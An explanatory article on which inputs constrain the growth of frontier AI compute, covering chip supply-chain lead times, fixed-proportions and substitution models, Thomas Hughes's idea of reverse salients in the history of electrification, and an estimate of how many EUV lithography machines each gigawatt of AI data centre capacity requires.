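# Which Enabling Technologies Limit the Pace of Frontier AI

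## How AI computing capacity is produced, and what it means for one input to be the limit

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A handful of companies train them on very large numbers of specialised chips, whose capacity to do arithmetic is called compute. Producing compute takes a long industrial chain: machines that print circuits, factories that process silicon, memory makers, packaging lines, server assembly, networks, buildings and power stations. A shortage at one point can limit the compute that reaches AI developers even when every other part is plentiful. Most people in the industry call the scarce part a bottleneck, and the historian Thomas Hughes called a lagging component of this kind a reverse salient. Economists call it a binding constraint, meaning that more of this input would raise total output now, while more of the others would not.

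The five biggest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

### Units of compute and power

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and rate a chip by how many it does per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10^15 per second. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A single H100 at full speed would take about 16,000 years to do that many, while 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak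 speed would take a little over six months.

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, and a chip performs below its rating when it has to wait for data from memory or the network. The gap between rating and performance can be large when developers run finished models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of findings, put one year's growth at 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents and 2.6-fold for raw compute.

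The size of a data centre is also measured by its electric power. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data centre rack. The largest sites need a gigawatt (a billion watts), which is roughly the average demand of Seattle. A gigawatt of IT capacity covers only the servers, not cooling or conversion losses, and at over 100 kilowatts per rack it can power at most about 720,000 Blackwell chips. In March 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion to build and about $10 billion a year to rent.

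### From lithography machine to powered building

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank IAPS, explains that each AI chip is designed for one particular manufacturing process. The designer sends the layout to a fabrication plant, or fab. For nearly all leading AI chips, that fab belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

The fab works on wafers, discs of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, develop the coating, and etch away the material left exposed. They repeat this for each layer. On TSMC's 3-nanometre process (the number is a label for a manufacturing generation), Patel counts about 70 printed layers, 20 of which need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Cutting the finished wafer yields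 the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the chip's calculations.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own factories. HBM consists of stacked memory chips with vertical wires running through the silicon. TSMC joins the memory to logic in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Packaging cannot start until the memory arrives, so a missing stack can delay a finished logic die.

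Assemblers mount the packaged chips in servers and the servers in racks. Network cables and switches connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The racks need a building with power and, because they are so dense, liquid cooling. Epoch AI, which tracks construction by satellite, treats interior work, rack installation and networking as a single period from the finished roof to first operation.

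Lead time, the wait between ordering an input or a factory and having it in use, runs from weeks to years along this chain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates it for most of the factories and buildings. Epoch AI has separately estimated how long before a chip ships each of its components is used, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives build times for the largest data centers.

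| Step | Usual lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a new chip | A year or longer | IAPS |
| Delivery of lithography machines | 12 to 18 months | Epoch AI |
| Upgrading an existing fab | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Building a new fab | 2 to 3 years; 4 to 5 with permits and preparation | Patel; Epoch AI |
| Making the logic die | About 16 weeks before the chip ships | Epoch AI |
| Memory and packaging | About 8 weeks before the chip ships | Epoch AI |
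| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year | Epoch AI |
| Fitting out a finished building with racks and network | About 150 days | Epoch AI |
| Building a data centre | Under a year at the fastest; typically 1 to 2 years | Patel; Epoch AI |
| From breaking ground to a full gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |
| Building a very large power plant | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI |

A logic die takes sixteen weeks to get from an existing production line to the customer. A later Epoch AI method uses ten weeks because it starts counting when the wafer is complete. While the line has room, a shortage can clear in a few months. Once the line is full, making more chips requires another line, and the wait becomes years. These waits overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total delay. In October 2026, TSMC said it would build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and start making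 chips there by mid-2028, Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. Chips from its first wafers would ship about four months after production starts. A developer who wanted a building ready for them could break ground as late as 2027.

Companies can also speed up the construction of data centres, which they have not so far managed with fabs. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years normal. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait, because larger orders require slower steps. A company that once rented chips must buy them, then build data centres for them, and eventually pay for new fabs. Epoch AI therefore expected growth to slow soon, but industry-wide sales had not shown this by October 2026. By its count, the computing power of the AI chips sold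 each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### What developers use compute for

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, in runs that last weeks or months. Inference is running a finished model for its users. Research experiments are smaller runs that staff use to test ideas before committing to a large one. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats the total number of chips as a key factor in research, training and deployment.

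A company short of chips can protect one use by taking chips from another. Epoch AI estimated that even if developers' total stock of chips grew more slowly, they could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. Growing customer demand, however, requires more compute for running models. In March 2026 Patel estimated that if Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added $60 billion of revenue over ten months, it would need about $40 billion of compute, or four more gigawatts, to serve that demand, before adding any for research.

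Training data differs from chips because the same text can be used in any number of training runs and costs almost nothing to copy, while a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Companies therefore don't have to wait for data as they do for wafers. Developers can still run short of new material that is good enough to train on. One remedy is to have models write or grade the material, which also uses compute.

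### The fixed-proportions rule

Inside a single chip the inputs combine in fixed proportions. A spare logic die cannot replace a missing stack of memory. Economists write the rule for such cases as

output = min(a₁x₁, a₂x₂, …, aₙxₙ)

where x is the quantity of each input and a is the number of units of output that one unit of the input can support. The smallest term sets the output, whatever the size of the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry has these supplies in a given month:

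| Input | Supply | Needed per chip | Chips it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 300,000 | 1 | 300,000 |
| Memory stacks | 600,000 | 6 | 100,000 |
| Packaging slots | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
| New power | 168 megawatts | 1.4 kilowatts | 120,000 |

If memory limits the industry to putting 100,000 chips to work, doubling the supply of logic dies doesn't raise that number, and the extra dies go into storage. Doubling the supply of memory raises it only to 120,000, because power then runs out. Another 42 megawatts would raise it to 150,000, the limit set by packaging. The gain from removing one limit therefore depends on how soon the next is reached, and forecasts based on a single input tend to overstate that gain.

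*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) sets out the idea in general form for a different problem, choosing economic reforms in developing countries. It assigns each constraint a number, λ, for the direct gain from loosening it slightly. A constraint that does not bind has a λ of zero. Until output reaches 120,000 in the example, λ is zero for logic dies and one sixth of a chip per stack for memory. Loosening one constraint also changes how severe the others are, and these side effects can add to the gain or even reverse it. Hausmann and colleagues thought the side effects nearly impossible to work out in advance, and advised reformers to target the constraint with the largest λ. Side effects are easier to work out for chip supply, since more chips will predictably need more power.

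People often apply the rule to growth rates. In a teaching calculator from Stanford, usable compute grows as fast as the slowest-growing of chips, memory bandwidth, energy and networks. That holds only if the slowest-growing input is already the scarce one. In the example, the supply of logic dies could stay flat while the supply of every other input doubled, and output would still double. According to the calculator's own notes, the inputs also depend on one another, power shortages differ by region, and training and inference strain different parts of the system.

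### When one input can stand in for another

Given time, most industries find some way around a missing input. Designers can draw up chips that need less memory, and operators can keep old chips running. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It appears in the constant-elasticity production function, which for two inputs is

Y = [s·x₁^ρ + (1 − s)·x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

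In words: raise each input to the power ρ, take a weighted average with weights s and 1 − s, and undo the power at the end. As σ approaches zero the formula turns into the fixed-proportions rule. At σ = 1 it becomes a product of the inputs, each raised to its weight, and as σ grows without limit it becomes a plain weighted average, in which either input will do. With equal weights, and both inputs and output starting at 1, it gives these results:

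| Elasticity σ | Output when the first input falls by half | Output when the second input grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 5.5 |

Halving one input reduces output by between a quarter and a half, depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The elasticity makes a much larger difference when one input far outgrows the other. Output then has a ceiling only if σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, for example, an unlimited supply of the second input would only double output. Whether AI systems that do research could make up for scarce chips depends largely on σ.

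The elasticity depends on the stage of the supply chain and the time available to adjust. It is close to zero for a chip already in production but can be high between uses of the same factory. TSMC is moving some of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips come from the 5-nanometre family, however, so some of the capacity gained for one generation of AI chips may come from another. In March 2026 Patel thought the easiest substitution was over, because chipmakers had already shifted so much capacity from phones and PCs to AI that little remained.

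### Signs of a binding constraint, and how they mislead

Analysts can't experiment with the world's supply of memory, so they infer which input is binding from indirect evidence. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use four tests from development economics that go back to *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). If an input is binding, its price should be high, more of it should increase investment and growth, firms should be trying to get around the shortage, and firms that need little of it should do better than firms that need a lot. Santos and Hani add that an input binds only relative to the others, so studying one input alone cannot show whether it is the binding one.

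Price is the most natural sign of which input is the limit, but it is unreliable in AI hardware. Memory makers have raised their prices steeply. TSMC has not, on Patel's account, and in June 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that it would be a long time before the company could meet demand and that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before …’*). Santos and Hani describe the same problem with subsidised electricity and rationed credit, whose prices no longer reflect how scarce they are. They instead use a shadow price, an estimate of what buyers would pay. Rental rates give a hint of that price for chips. Patel had seen AI developers sign two- and three-year rentals of H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, for a chip that costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Even rents adjust slowly, because most capacity is on multi-year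 contracts. Prices can also rise without scarcity. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but by Epoch AI's figures the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

A sold-out order book doesn't show that a supplier is the bottleneck, because several suppliers can be sold out at once. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," Wei said at a June 2026 news conference, as reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026). A month earlier, all three makers of HBM were also effectively sold out, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). At most one of those shortages limits the output of a given chip at a given moment. Buyers who fear a shortage also have reason to order more than they need. A full order book may also reflect who signed first. Patel says that when Google went back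 to TSMC for more capacity, it was offered perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026 because Nvidia had committed earlier. The shortage that limited Google at that point did not necessarily limit Nvidia.

A high share of total supply going to AI suggests that AI firms can no longer get more by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI reasonably concluded from this that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held back production more than logic did. Four AI chip designers took over 90% of the 2025 supply of packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of logic. However, packaging and HBM have almost no customers outside AI, so AI's share would be high even in a glut. By Epoch AI's own figures, the four designers still took 80 to 85% of packaging after that bottleneck had eased. A low share can also mislead, if other customers will not give up their supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* has since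 named TSMC's 3-nanometre logic capacity as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest.

Idle stock is the evidence that most directly applies the fixed-proportions rule, because an input that is piling up cannot be the limit. Chips in a warehouse point to a lack of power or buildings. Patel says Google had the opposite problem, with data centre space that it could not fill with its own chips. The analyst still has to know why the stock is idle. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 of its H200 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI notes that they were probably meant for Chinese customers and awaiting export approval. Much other inventory is still in production.

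Customers sometimes pay for a supplier's expansion. According to Epoch AI, some have reportedly offered to fund new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines for them. This is strong evidence that they expect a shortage, because few buyers would do it for a part they could get elsewhere. However, it is evidence about supply at the time of delivery. For example, Patel says Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, but that is little evidence of whether power limits Google today. A buyer may also pay to keep capacity from a rival.

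The evidence is stronger when the supply of one input jumps and output follows. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. As packaging became less scarce, memory became scarcer, much as the rule predicts. Even here, the cause is hard to isolate because other things changed in the same months. New US export controls closed the Chinese market for HBM, and chip designers moved to products that carry far more memory, so Epoch AI attributes the change to a shift in who was buying as well as to growth in American demand.

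## How historians explain components that hold a system back

Economic tests can identify the scarce input at a given moment, but they don't explain why it fell behind or predict what engineers will do about it. Historians of technology have studied both questions in older industries, especially electricity supply. The memorials in the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes* credit Hughes, a historian who first trained as an engineer, with defining the field's vocabulary. He set out his theory in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, and extended it in a 1987 essay, "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems".

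Hughes studied whole systems and defined them broadly. His 1987 list of components includes generators and transformers, but also utility companies, investment banks, university research, regulatory laws and coal mines (quoted in Joerges, 1999, *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems*). A system's environment is whatever influences it but lies outside its control. Growing systems tend to absorb parts of their environment, which removes sources of uncertainty.

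### From a lagging part to a problem someone can solve

The parts of a growing system rarely improve at the same pace. Hughes uses the term "reverse salients" for components that "fall behind or out of line", which slows or stops the growth of the whole system. His simplest example is Edison's early light bulbs, whose filaments had to last longer before anyone could develop the rest of the lighting system. In a mid-1980s interview with American Heritage, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes traced the term to a college lecture on the battle of Verdun. His instructor used it for a German bulge into the French line, which the French then concentrated on correcting.

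Before engineers can fix a lag, or reverse salient, they have to restate it as a critical problem that is specific enough to work on. The same lag can usually be restated in several ways. Mulder (2010), in the lecture slides *Systems Approach*, adds that a good restatement makes a solution much more likely, and that failure to find one may encourage people to build a rival system. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, treats critical problems as technical, but says reverse salients can also include missing finance or a hostile local government.

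Hughes used the term "system builders" for the inventors, engineers, managers and financiers who lead a system through successive stages of growth. Their work extends beyond machines. Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyroscopic compass for ships around 1910, seldom found a manufacturer willing to give up an established product line for a new device. Hughes (1991) recounts in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that Sperry often had to create both an invention and a company to make and sell it.

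A system that keeps correcting its lags gains what Hughes called momentum. By analogy with physics, the system has mass (equipment, buildings and organisations), a rate of growth and a direction set by its goals. People whose skills and jobs depend on the system add to its momentum. Hughes thought such systems resist abrupt change, though he denied that they run themselves. Because of this resistance, large companies favour conservative inventions, which correct a lag and preserve the existing system. Radical inventions, which start new systems, fail more often.

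### How alternating current replaced direct current

Edison's companies supplied direct current at low voltage. This worked efficiently only within a couple of kilometres of a generator, according to an article by Tom Standage that Campbell, in *Reverse Salients*, quotes. The physics is simple. Sending power P at voltage V takes a current of P/V, and a wire with resistance R turns part of that power into heat:

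loss = (P/V)² × R

At a fixed voltage, reaching a customer twice as far away with the same power loss takes a wire with twice the length and twice the cross-sectional area, and so four times the copper. Raising the voltage was the obvious remedy, since doubling it cuts the loss to a quarter, but lamps needed low voltage, and engineers in the 1880s had no cheap way to step direct current down near the customer.

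Mulder's slides show how the same lag led to competing critical problems. Engineers who kept direct current could look for better transmission, or for small power stations cheap enough to put in every district. Edison introduced a three-wire circuit, which doubled the voltage between the outer wires, and tried new arrangements of generators and storage batteries. According to *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap* (Dedehayir and Mäkinen, 2008), these measures helped but did not remove the limit.

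Edison's rivals asked instead how to send power at high voltage and deliver it at low voltage. Transformers can do this with alternating current, and George Westinghouse's company had a working system by 1886. Westinghouse also bought Nikola Tesla's patents on alternating-current motors. Edison fought back with public demonstrations and an 1887 pamphlet, *A Warning*, which cited people killed by alternating current, but the new system became the standard.

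The business writer Nicholas Carr argues in *The Weakest Link* (strategy+business) that Edison was too attached to his own system to see that direct current was holding it back. Momentum suggests a less personal explanation, since Edison's companies had equipment and staff committed to direct current. Both explanations are consistent with other inventors having identified the problem.

Alternating current then developed a lag of its own. As engineers raised the voltage on long lines, power escaped between the wires. Shields, citing a 1976 article by Hughes, reports that three engineers working independently at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell University eventually solved this problem.

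London's electricity supply lagged early in the twentieth century for political rather than technical reasons. Chicago had a single large system with low costs, while greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. A Londoner might use a different kind of electricity at home, at the office and in the street. Hughes found British engineers and equipment as good as those elsewhere. He blamed a series of Acts of Parliament, beginning in 1882, that kept networks within parish and county boundaries so that local governments could regulate or buy them.

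### Why Hughes avoided the word "bottleneck"

Hughes told American Heritage that he found "bottleneck" "too rigid, too simple". A bottle has one fixed neck, while a military front advances at some points and falls back at others, so its weak point changes as the army moves. Hughes also stressed that a part can be behind only in relation to something else, much as Santos and Hani say of economic constraints.

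"Bottleneck" is accurate enough for a single month's output of AI chips, when every quantity is fixed and the fixed-proportions rule identifies the limiting input. Hughes's term, "reverse salient", is more useful over several years, when suppliers expand, designers change the product and governments change the rules.

### Who decides which part is lagging

In his 1969 paper *The Direction of Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why firms work on some problems and not others. He wrote that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, namely some of those that people happen to formulate and pursue. He called the events that direct attention to particular problems "focusing devices."

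A technical imbalance is one such device. If a factory installs a faster machine and its transmission or controls cannot keep up, the engineers know what to work on next. *Apresentação*, Pelaez's (2012) introduction to Rosenberg's paper, describes three other influences: resistance from workers, threats to the supply of raw materials, and regulation to protect health and the environment. Rosenberg was arguing against economists who thought that firms simply followed prices. On Pelaez's summary, prices may reflect the effects of these pressures without setting the direction of research, which is another reason to be wary of using price to find the limiting input.

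Hughes and Rosenberg described much the same thing, though Hughes's concept also covers laws and organisations. Dedehayir and Mäkinen consider Rosenberg's concept adequate for a purely technical or economic analysis. Neither concept specifies who decides which component is lagging.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie took up that question in a 1987 study of missile guidance. The gyroscope was the lagging part if the goal was accuracy, but not all the organisations involved put accuracy first. As Hughes summarises the study, Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy, sometimes at the expense of reliability and cost, partly because its experience and skills suited that problem. Other laboratories and manufacturers, working with government agencies, chose guidance technology that favoured reliability and low cost, so a gyroscope too inaccurate for Draper could have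 been good enough for them. Improvements in accuracy then changed what military planners wanted missiles to do.

### An attempt to measure the gap

Historians had mostly identified reverse salients by narrative. Dedehayir and Mäkinen wanted a number, and they chose personal computers from 1996 to 2006 as their test. They defined the size of the lag at any time as a performance gap:

gap = performance the hardware offers − performance the software uses

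For hardware, the study used the clock speed of Intel and AMD processors and the maximum memory of Nvidia and ATI graphics chips. For software, it used the minimum processor speed and graphics memory that each computer game required. It then plotted the curves together and measured the vertical distance between them.

| Comparison | Hardware data points | Game data points | Gap, 1996–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
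| Processor speed (megahertz) | 161 | 1,207 | Widened until 2003, to a peak of about 2,300 MHz, then narrowed |
| Graphics memory (megabytes) | 88 | 1,083 | Widened throughout |

Games trailed the hardware every year, and Dedehayir and Mäkinen concluded that games were the reverse salient. But this gap is weak evidence that games held anything back, because a minimum requirement is the slowest machine on which a game will run, and publishers have a commercial reason to keep it low. Dedehayir and Mäkinen also suggest that developers waited for better hardware to spread among customers. If so, the lagging component was the old computers in people's homes, and games were adapting to them.

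The gap in graphics memory also widens partly because it is measured as a difference rather than a ratio. Graphics memory usually doubles from one level to the next. If the hardware offers 64 megabytes and games need 16, the gap is 48. If both double, the gap grows to 96, although games still use a quarter of the available memory.

The method also needs a common unit. Megahertz worked for both processors and games, but wafers and megawatts cannot be subtracted from each other. AI inputs can be compared by converting each into the number of chips it can support, as in the fixed-proportions example.

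### Objections and replies

The most common worry about the theory is that it relies on hindsight. Aircraft makers of the late 1920s wanted faster planes and knew that fixed landing gear caused too much drag. Some tried to make the wheels retract, but the hydraulic systems leaked. John Northrop instead wrapped the fixed wheels in a streamlined metal sheath, and by the mid-1930s he seemed to have chosen well. In 1937 Niels Christensen invented the O-ring, a cheap rubber seal that stopped the leaks, and retractable gear was routine by the end of the decade. According to strategy+business, everyone could see the lagging part years in advance, but they could not tell which restatement of the problem would win.

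Sperry's gyrocompass supports the same reply. Magnetic compasses had worked on wooden ships, but the magnetic fields of iron hulls and electric motors made them inaccurate, and longer-range guns made those errors more serious. Inventors knew about the problem before anyone had solved it, and with funding from an arms race, several had gyrocompasses ready by the eve of the First World War. Hindsight is therefore less of a problem for identifying the lagging component than for predicting how it will be fixed. Edison remains a counterexample, because he knew his system better than anyone and still misjudged what was wrong with it.

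The criticism that the concept is vague is harder to answer. Joerges found that researchers in this field put little effort into defining a system before making sweeping generalisations. If laws, banks and mines all belong to the system, a historian can trace almost any disappointment to a lagging part. Hughes himself was sometimes vague. In 1987 he attributed the stalling of nuclear power to reverse salients but, as Shields points out, did not specify them. The historian Shannon Brown, who studied how the US Army adopted electrical technology, found that the obstacles were administrative and came from the preferences of individual officers, which Brown considered rational in their military context.

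Shields' answer is to narrow the definition. For him a part counts as a reverse salient only under four conditions:

- The system around it is actively expanding.
- People able to fix the problem have identified it, or could.
- The system cannot reach an important goal without fixing it.
- The problem is specific to this system and would not hold back every technology in the same society.

These conditions exclude a general shortage of capital, for example. They would also make an electricity shortage hard to classify if it delayed new factories and housing as much as data centres.

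Under the third condition, the label depends on the goal. Hughes had already defined such a component as one that falls behind as the system "evolves toward a goal", so anyone who applies the theory has to name the goal first. An AI developer that wants the largest possible training run and one that wants to serve more customers could reasonably disagree about what is holding them back.

Some lags also last for decades. In the mid-1980s Hughes told American Heritage that nuclear waste disposal was a current example, and the United States still has no permanent site for spent fuel from its nuclear power stations. Defenders can reply that Hughes never claimed every lag would be fixed. He wrote that a lag which resists correction may lead to a competing system, and Mulder allows that some lags lie dormant. This is a fair reading of Hughes, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because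 the theory fits equally well whether engineers fix a lag, replace it or leave it alone.

### Four predictions for AI

The theory can be tested if it includes deadlines. Hughes set none, but they can be based on lead times in the AI supply chain. For example, a two-year chip shortage would reveal little about the theory, but a shortage that outlasted a full round of new factories would be surprising if the theory were right. On that basis, Hughes's and Rosenberg's work supports four predictions.

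1. **The lag moves.** Makers of PVC plastic first struggled to process the material, then to make good products from it. Later they faced concern about the health of people exposed to waste from their factories, and finally the finding that vinyl chloride causes cancer. In AI, the shift from packaging to memory in 2025 fits this pattern. The prediction fails if one input remains the limit after its suppliers have had time and money to build new capacity.

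2. **Effort and money flow to the lag.** In 1829, when trains rarely exceeded 10 miles an hour, the owners of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for the best locomotive. The winner, the Rocket, reached 30. It would count against the prediction if makers of the scarcest AI input left their expansion plans unchanged, or if most new investment went to inputs that were already plentiful. Rosenberg's work suggests how that could happen, since people fund the problems they have formulated, and they may have formulated the wrong one.

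3. **Solved problems return.** The magnetic compass became a problem again because shipbuilders had improved everything around it. Hughes made this into a general model, in which deliberate changes to some components often cause unintended faults in others. In computing, Carr had already described refrigeration as a lag that had come back, on his blog Rough Type. If inputs that catch up stay ahead through several generations of AI chips, the model does not apply here.

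4. **Engineers design around a lag they cannot repair.** Alternating current is the classic case, but the change can be slow. Dutch engineers tried to keep windmills in use for drainage by improving the sails, adding auxiliary power and generating electricity on the side, until cheaper energy and rising wages defeated them. For AI, the prediction implies that a long shortage of one input should lead designers to use less of it for each unit of computing, or to replace it. Memory is an early test, because chip designers have been adding more of it to each product even as it has become scarcer.

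## Logic chips and the lithography machines that print them

Patel's history of the AI boom fits the prediction that the lag moves. In March 2026 he said that the limit on AI computing had been packaging first, then power and data centres, and was now chip manufacture again. He expects it to be ASML's EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. Companies eased the earlier shortages because packaging lines and data centres are fairly simple to build (Amazon has finished a data centre in eight months). Fabs take longer to build, and making more of the lithography machines they use is even harder.

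### How an EUV machine prints a wafer

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is roughly

feature size = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the chipmaker's process. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and hold water between the lens and the wafer, which gives an NA of 1.35. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light at an NA of 0.33. For the same k, they print features about 3.5 times finer. A chipmaker without EUV has to build up each fine layer from several coarser exposures, a method called multi-patterning.

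The machine makes EUV light by dropping tiny beads of tin and hitting each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread and shape the tin, and the third heats it until it gives off the light. Glass and air absorb light of this wavelength, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per machine, each coated with many very thin layers. A small flaw in a mirror's coating or curve can ruin the image.

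The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages, which move in opposite directions and accelerate at about nine times gravity. The machine scans a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, stops, shifts to the next field, and repeats this dozens of times. Exposing the whole wafer once is called an EUV pass. Each layer must align with the previous one to within about 3 nanometres. Because small errors add up, most moving parts must be accurate to less than a nanometre.

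### Why the machines are hard to multiply

Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. The German company Zeiss is the main optics supplier, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them. Each machine has 18 mirrors, so even 65 machines a year require fewer than 1,200, and making them is closer to craft work than mass production. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it. The process takes many months.

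Benzinga's transcript, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), contains a small example of this dependence. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company would stop building one of its EUV models around the end of 2026 because it would have used up the optics Zeiss makes for that model.

These difficulties slow growth but don't prevent it. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview transcribed by Earnings Whispers that the company expected to ship over 50% more of the machines in 2026 than in 2025. Starting from nothing is much slower. After ASML had a working EUV machine, it took another five to seven years to reach mass production, which is one reason Patel doubts that China will make many by 2030.

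### How many machines a gigawatt needs

Patel worked out how much lithography goes into a gigawatt of data centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips. The logic takes about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometre process, each with 20 EUV passes:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

A gigawatt also needs about 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of memory, which bring the total to roughly 2 million passes. He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

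75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 / 590,000 = about 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March 2026, and he expected ASML to add about 70 that year and 80 the next, rising to about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 in 2030, enough for about 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year if all of them were used for AI.

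The 3-nanometre logic accounts for only 1.1 million of the 2 million passes. The other 900,000 or so are spread over 176,000 wafers, at about five passes per wafer, and nearly all of them are for memory. A lithography shortage would therefore affect memory makers as well as TSMC. ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026 are consistent with this split, with 51% of machine sales going to logic makers and 49% to memory makers (ASML, 2026), although those figures include older types of machine and machines that make chips for every purpose.

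Two hundred gigawatts is ten times the roughly 20 that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. By the same arithmetic, the EUV machines already in fabs in March could have supported 71 to 86 gigawatts a year, although most of them were being used for other products. The world's stock of EUV machines is therefore probably not what limits AI chips today.

Plans for 2030 are much larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week, or 52 a year, which Patel considers feasible because it is about a quarter of the ceiling. But Patel thinks Anthropic and Google need about as much each, and Elon Musk wants to launch 100 gigawatts a year into orbit. The four figures add up to 256 gigawatts a year, not counting the chips needed for phones.

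### How the ceiling moves

The 75 wafers an hour is the least certain number in the estimate. In April 2026 ASML (2026) said it had raised the throughput of its NXE:3800E machine from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure. The rating is for a particular dose of light, and a chipmaker whose process needs a higher dose gets fewer wafers. Many machines in use are also older and slower. These factors probably explain much of the gap, but if the real average were 150 wafers an hour, the ceiling would double.

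Throughput is also rising. ASML expects its next model to process 260 wafers an hour, which should help with capacity around 2028, and expects to reach 330 by 2031 with a 1,000-watt light source. Patel left such improvements out for simplicity. If output in real fabs rose in proportion to these ratings, his figure of 75 would rise to about 85 and then 108, but only for new or upgraded machines.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of Patel's figures, without his rounding.

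| Assumption | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's case: 700 machines, 75 wafers an hour, all for AI | 3.4 | 207 |
| 85 wafers an hour | 3.0 | 235 |
| 108 wafers an hour | 2.3 | 298 |
| 230 wafers an hour (ASML's current rating) | 1.1 | 635 |
| Phones, PCs and other products take half the machine time | 3.4 | 103 |
| Three more EUV passes on every memory wafer | 4.2 | 165 |
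| Chips that draw 25% more power per wafer | 2.7 | 259 |
| Only the machines delivered by the end of 2029 (about 605) | 3.4 | 179 |

Memory makers could realistically add EUV passes to their wafers. ASML said in July that they were increasingly replacing multi-patterning with a single EUV exposure, which saves them money but uses more of the scarce EUV machines' time. Several of these changes will also happen together. If the machines process 108 wafers an hour and spend half their time on other products, the ceiling is about 150 gigawatts.

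A ceiling in gigawatts can also miss improvements in chip design that increase compute, which matters more for AI progress than power does. Suppose a new chip does twice as much computing per wafer. If it also draws twice the power per wafer, a gigawatt needs half as many wafers and the ceiling doubles to about 400 gigawatts. If it draws the same power as before, the ceiling stays at about 200. In both cases, the same number of EUV passes produces twice the compute.

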